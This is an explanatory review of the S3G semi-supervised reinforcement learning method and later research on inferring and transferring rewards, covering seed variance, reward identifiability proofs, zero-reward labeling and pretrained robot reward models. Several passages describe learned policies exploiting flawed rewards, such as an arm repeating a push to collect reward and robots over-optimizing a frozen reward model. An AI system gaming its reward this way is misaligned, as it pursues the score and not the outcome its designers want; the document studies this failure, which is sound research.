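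Reinforcement learning results can vary widely between seeds. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) used ten seeds in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, a study of simulated robots that meet unfamiliar colors and backgrounds. On a task where a robotic finger spins an object, one of their comparison methods averaged 465 points with a standard deviation of 314. With only three seeds, that average would typically have been off by about 180 points. S3G uses a different training algorithm, which may well be steadier, but the published averages don't show whether it is.

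S3G outperformed the labeled-only policy on all four tasks. If the two were equally good, this would happen by chance about one time in sixteen. That result, together with three leads of 23 points, makes a real improvement on these tasks likely. The 6-point lead over reward regression on the cheetah is much less certain, and so are the exact sizes of all the gaps.

### How far do the tasks reach?

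The policies were small even for 2016. Finn and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 40 units each for three of the tasks, which meant about 2,700 parameters for the cheetah. The policy for the fourth task, the arm with vision, added three layers for processing images. If Guo, Singh and Lewis were right about limited capacity, a well-shaped reward is more likely to help small networks, so S3G's advantage over the oracle could shrink with larger ones.

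The arm task with vision is also an easier test than its name suggests. Before training in the unlabeled settings, Finn and colleagues copied the labeled-only policy's image-processing layers into both the S3G policy and the reward network. Performance was similar whether they trained these layers further or kept them fixed, so they concluded that the original visual features were good enough. That makes sense when the main change is where the target appears in the image. The experiment doesn't test whether the inferred reward would still work with a new background, such as kitchen tiles.

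The obstacle and cheetah tasks also fit poorly with the assumption that all settings come from one distribution. Each has just one labeled height and one unlabeled height, and the researchers deliberately made the unlabeled wall taller. Random selection would have made the labeled wall taller about half the time. The harder setting makes S3G's gains more impressive in one respect, because the method had to extrapolate. But two chosen heights are too few to establish how well it works across a natural range of variation, such as the walls a robot would come across in practice. The researchers also designed both the tasks and the method, so the tasks may happen to suit it.

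### Did anyone repeat the experiments?

Finn and colleagues released code for reproducing the simulations, and a few hundred to 2,000 runs per policy is a modest amount of simulated practice. Even so, a search found no independent reruns and no later paper that uses S3G as a baseline, a standard method to which new ones are compared.

*GPLAC* (Singh, Yang and Levine, 2017) is a later paper that shares an author with S3G. Its robot learned to push a mug from demonstrations in a single environment, plus a varied collection of pictures labeled only by whether they contained a mug. The researchers compared their method with two others for using such pictures. S3G would not have fitted this comparison, because it learns by acting in the new settings, where their robot never practiced. They also assumed that the environments differed in appearance but very little physically, whereas most of S3G's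 tasks change the physics or the height of a barrier.

Hansen and colleagues, who include Abbeel, came closer to S3G's problem: their robot continues to learn in a new environment without any reward, though it doesn't try to infer one. During ordinary training, their network also learns to predict which action the robot took from the images before and after it. In the new environment, these predictions can still be checked against the robot's actual actions, so the network keeps learning from them and adjusts how it processes images. This improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments. Their main simulated control experiments compared the method with policies that didn't adapt, including one trained on randomly varied colors, but not with S3G. The two methods would suit different changes. Adjusting how a robot processes images can help when the colors are new, but there is no obvious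 reason why it would teach a simulated cheetah to jump higher.

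## Can a reward learned in one setting be trusted in another?

S3G infers a reward from behavior in the lab and uses it in the kitchen. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is not guaranteed to work. If the dynamics change at all, a reward that perfectly explains an agent's behavior in the old setting may produce the wrong behavior in the new one. Their proof covers the usual models of how behavior depends on reward, including the maximum-entropy model.

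### One behavior, two opposite rewards

Their example is an agent on a grid of squares that can try to move up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery. An agent that tries to go right lands on the square to the right, the one diagonally up and right, or the one diagonally down and right, each with a probability of one third. The other three actions slip in the same way. The reward depends on where the agent lands. These two reward functions, for example, lead to the same behavior:

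| Where the agent lands | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under A and also under B, where the average is (−1 + 2 + 2)/3. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and going up or down earns 0. An agent trained on either reward therefore keeps going right. Once the floor dries, every move is straight, so the agent should still go right under A but go left under B. Someone who has only watched it on the slippery floor can't tell which it should do.

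Even a tiny change in the dynamics at a single state can be enough. The demonstrations don't limit the size of the hidden difference between two such rewards, so it can be large enough to outweigh a very small change in the floor. This is a worst case, though, and Reward B is an odd thing to want. Skalse and Abate note that the outlook may improve if the true reward is probably simple and the learning algorithm prefers simple rewards, but they leave a detailed analysis of that case to later work.

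Reward B has to depend on where the agent lands, whereas S3G's reward depends only on the state and the action. That doesn't remove the problem. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent now gets credit for the state it is likely to reach and pays for the state it leaves. Over a long run the credits and payments cancel, so $R'$ leads to the same behavior as $R$. But they cancel only under the dynamics $T$ that went into the formula.

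Suppose a certain push lifts an ordinary cup to the shelf, and the reward network learns to reward the push itself rather than the cup's height. The same push barely moves a heavier cup, but the arm can still collect the reward again and again by repeating the push.

### What does this mean for S3G?

S3G keeps updating its reward in the new setting, but on the grid this can't show whether the true reward is A or B. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, and the runs on the dry floor have no rewards. S3G therefore learns the same thing either way and must be wrong in one case. It would probably move right, because the demonstrations contain many rightward moves. Guessing from the demonstrations is sensible for most robot tasks, since a cup on a shelf looks much the same in any kitchen.

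S3G had the information to tell A from B, however. Under B, the agent would have received −1 in the lab each time it landed straight to the right, but S3G's inferred reward doesn't use those scores. Reward regression does, so it could tell A from B on the grid, even though it did worse in the S3G experiments. Training a reward network on both the measured rewards and the demonstrations would remove this ambiguity. Its rewards would still be guesses in states that the lab never contained, which is the limit that Kazemipour and colleagues proved for monitored MDPs.

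### Demonstrations from more than one setting

A demonstration on the dry floor would also distinguish A from B, because the agent would go right under A and left under B. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when demonstrations under a second set of dynamics help in general. Many rewards can fit the demonstrations from one set of dynamics. The true reward must fit the demonstrations from every set, so adding a second set rules out many wrong rewards. Two suitable sets determine the reward except for a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect behavior.

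Earlier researchers found a yes-or-no test for whether two sets of dynamics are suitable, but it assumes perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it can fail when the number of demonstrations is limited. In their counterexample, the expert gets a reward for being in one of two states. Its actions have no effect under the first dynamics, and under the second, one action in one state slightly changes the odds of which state comes next. The two dynamics pass the test however small this effect is. But the expert acts almost at random in both cases, so the opposite of its reward fits the demonstrations nearly as well. An agent trained on that opposite reward does badly in a third setting, where actions matter.

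They replace the test with a measure of how different two sets of dynamics are. They prove that if at least two experts demonstrate the task under sufficiently different dynamics, the inferred reward transfers to any dynamics, with an error that shrinks as the reward explains the demonstrations more accurately. They also prove that a reward inferred from a single expert transfers only to dynamics close to the original. Another solution, which they credit to earlier work, is to make the reward depend only on the state, so that the arm could be rewarded for the cup being high but not for the action of pushing.

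On S3G's obstacle and cheetah tasks, all the demonstrations come from one wall height, and the new wall is two and a half times as high. That change is not small, so the single-expert result offers little reassurance. The arm with varying mass is more promising because its labeled settings cover a very wide range of masses, and therefore several different dynamics. S3G also succeeded most often on this task. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the tasks differ in many other ways and the proofs assume a finite number of states and actions.

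In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), including Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, let the learner choose the dynamics for the next demonstration. A robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The algorithm first tries every available set of dynamics in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the dynamics that would reveal the most about what is still uncertain.

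The researchers tested the method on sets of 100 small mazes with three possible goals. A version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of cycling through the mazes with 100. It often chose mazes that nobody could solve. If walls block every goal but the rest of the maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is better than another.

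If a new setting depends on an aspect of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveals, some error will remain no matter how often the expert repeats the task. S3G has this problem when its lab can't reproduce what matters in the kitchen. Villin and colleagues' method would help S3G's designers choose which lab settings to use, but so far it has been tried only in small simulated worlds with simple reward functions.

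### A reward that fails where it was learned

Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, found a more basic problem with rewards from neural networks. They inferred rewards for simulated walking robots from expert demonstrations, then threw away the policy and trained a new one from scratch on the final reward. The new policies often did far worse than the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. On a four-legged robot, the new policy got a negative true reward.

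Like S3G, the methods Sapora and colleagues tested alternate small updates to the reward and the policy. By the end of training, the reward network only has to correct the mistakes of a nearly finished policy. A new policy makes much cruder mistakes, which the network may no longer score correctly or may never have been trained on. Sapora and colleagues improved the results by training the reward on runs from the whole of training, averaging five reward networks, and occasionally restarting the policy. They also used a simulator to search for an extra shaping term that makes new policies learn faster. With all of these changes, policies trained on the inferred reward performed better than policies trained by direct imitation when they altered the lengths of the robots' limbs.

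S3G already has the first of these safeguards, because its pool keeps earlier runs. It also returns the policy trained alongside the reward, so nobody has to train a new one from the final reward. S3G's good results therefore don't show that its reward would be useful in a third setting. Someone using the reward in another kitchen would probably have to keep updating it there.

### What if every missing reward were zero?

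Three of S3G's five authors, Tianhe Yu, Finn and Levine, later returned to the problem of experience without rewards in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new. Only some of the recordings have rewards. The researchers gave every unlabeled step the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero, instead of inferring the missing rewards.

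Giving unlabeled data a reward of zero makes many of the labels wrong. In one check, about 60% of the unlabeled data came from successful attempts at the task. But wrong labels can do little harm. Suppose that a random tenth of the recordings have rewards and the rest get zero. The average reward for each action in each state falls to a tenth of its true value, so the best action stays the same, and the agent has ten times as much data for learning what its actions do.

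The table compares this with other ways to use the same recordings. AntMaze has a four-legged robot in a maze, Meta-World has an arm that opens and closes doors and drawers, and Hopper has a one-legged robot. "Selected" means the agent used only the unlabeled steps that seemed likely to lead to high rewards. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Labeled data only | Predicted rewards | Zero rewards | Zero rewards, selected | True rewards |
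|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| AntMaze, large | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 47.1 | 50.2 |
| Meta-World, average | 33.4 | 41.0 | 56.4 | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| Hopper, expert and random data | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, expert and mediocre data | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 78.3 | 64.6 |

Zero rewards outperformed predicted rewards in every row of the table. Yu and colleagues attribute this to overestimates in the predicted rewards, the same weakness that Finn and colleagues expected in reward regression. Zero is the lowest possible reward, so it can't be an overestimate and won't train the policy to repeat failures mislabeled as successes.

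The method works best when the labeled and unlabeled data come from the same mix of situations, or when a few expert recordings have rewards and many varied, poorer ones don't. It can also help when the unlabeled recordings are much better than the labeled ones, because the learning algorithm stays close to the behavior in its data. It hurts when the labeled data are mediocre and the unlabeled data are random. In that case, giving the unlabeled data zero rewards lowered the Hopper score from 28.7 to 9.9, although selecting which unlabeled data to use raised it to 33.2.

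For S3G's problem, zero rewards would be a poor choice because the lab runs and the kitchen runs come from different distributions. An arm trained on these labels would get zero reward for everything it did in a kitchen. Zero rewards are better suited to the version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning that Amodei and colleagues proposed, where the episodes with rewards are chosen at random.

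### Robots that predict how long a task will take

More recent work gets its rewards from large pretrained models. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) started with a 3-billion-parameter model pretrained on images and text from the web. Using recordings of people operating robots, they trained it to imitate the operator's next action and to predict how many steps remained until the task was done.

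The second prediction replaces the reward. If $d(o_t, g)$ is the predicted number of steps from observation $o_t$ to goal $g$, the reward for one step is

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

If the prediction falls from 40 steps to 37, the robot gets a reward of 3. If it then drops the object and the prediction rises to 60, it gets −23. The reward therefore guides the robot all the way to the goal. Finn and colleagues suspected that this kind of shaping explained S3G's better results. The prediction is also used to detect success, and an attempt ends once the predicted number of steps is close to zero. The reward also lets the robot become faster than its teachers. In a simple simulation, the demonstrations took a detour through five points before heading for the goal, but after practicing with this reward, the policy went almost straight there.

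The main test on physical robots had them push colored blocks around a table, following instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". One person looked after three or four robots, mostly putting back blocks that had fallen off. In about 20 hours of practice, success rose from about 62% to between 87% and 88%. The practice added only about 3% more episodes to the full set of recordings for this kind of task. In simulation, using eight times as many human demonstrations raised success from 45% to 60%, while spending 10% more robot time on practice raised it to 75%.

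The researchers then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which had not appeared in the robot recordings. A banana spins if the robot pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from about 63% to 85%, and the robots had learned to push the middle or the tips. This is close to S3G's goal of having a robot improve through practice in a situation without measured rewards. The paper doesn't cite S3G, and its method differs in important ways. People supply the demonstrations, and a frozen copy of the model gives the rewards, so the rewards don't change as the robot practices.

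S3G's experiments suggest that a frozen reward is risky, since reward regression, which used one, did badly. Pretraining seems to matter a lot. When Ghasemipour and colleagues used a reward model with the same design but no pretraining, the results varied widely between runs, and with little data the robots barely improved. Even with the pretrained reward, success rates could fall again if practice continued past its best point, which the researchers link to optimizing the reward too hard. The model may also misjudge failures that the demonstrations never contained. And in a simulated task where one arm inserts a peg into a socket held by the other, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was fully in, so the researchers had to add a true success signal.

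### What do today's reward models get wrong?

Liang and colleagues tested current reward models on 1,117 robot videos. The best ones ranked complete attempts well, so they can pick out the successful runs from a large collection. They are much less reliable at scoring each moment of an attempt, because their scores tend to follow the time elapsed, even when the robot has stopped making progress or has undone its own work.

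A common test misses this weakness because it checks whether a model gives higher scores to later frames of a successful demonstration, and a model that tracked only elapsed time would pass. Liang and colleagues therefore looked for real attempts in which later frames were not always closer to success. In these, the robot moves without effect, puts the object in the wrong place, or completes the task and then spoils the result. One model that was good at filtering completed attempts was the worst at detecting such setbacks.

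How much these errors matter depends on how the robot uses the score. A roughly correct order is enough for a person sorting recordings, but a policy that trains on the score for hours will learn to exploit its errors. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a frozen reward model made a robot succeed more often but also handle the wrong object more often. S3G's continued updates could in principle correct such an error, if the network responds to the object and not only to the room.
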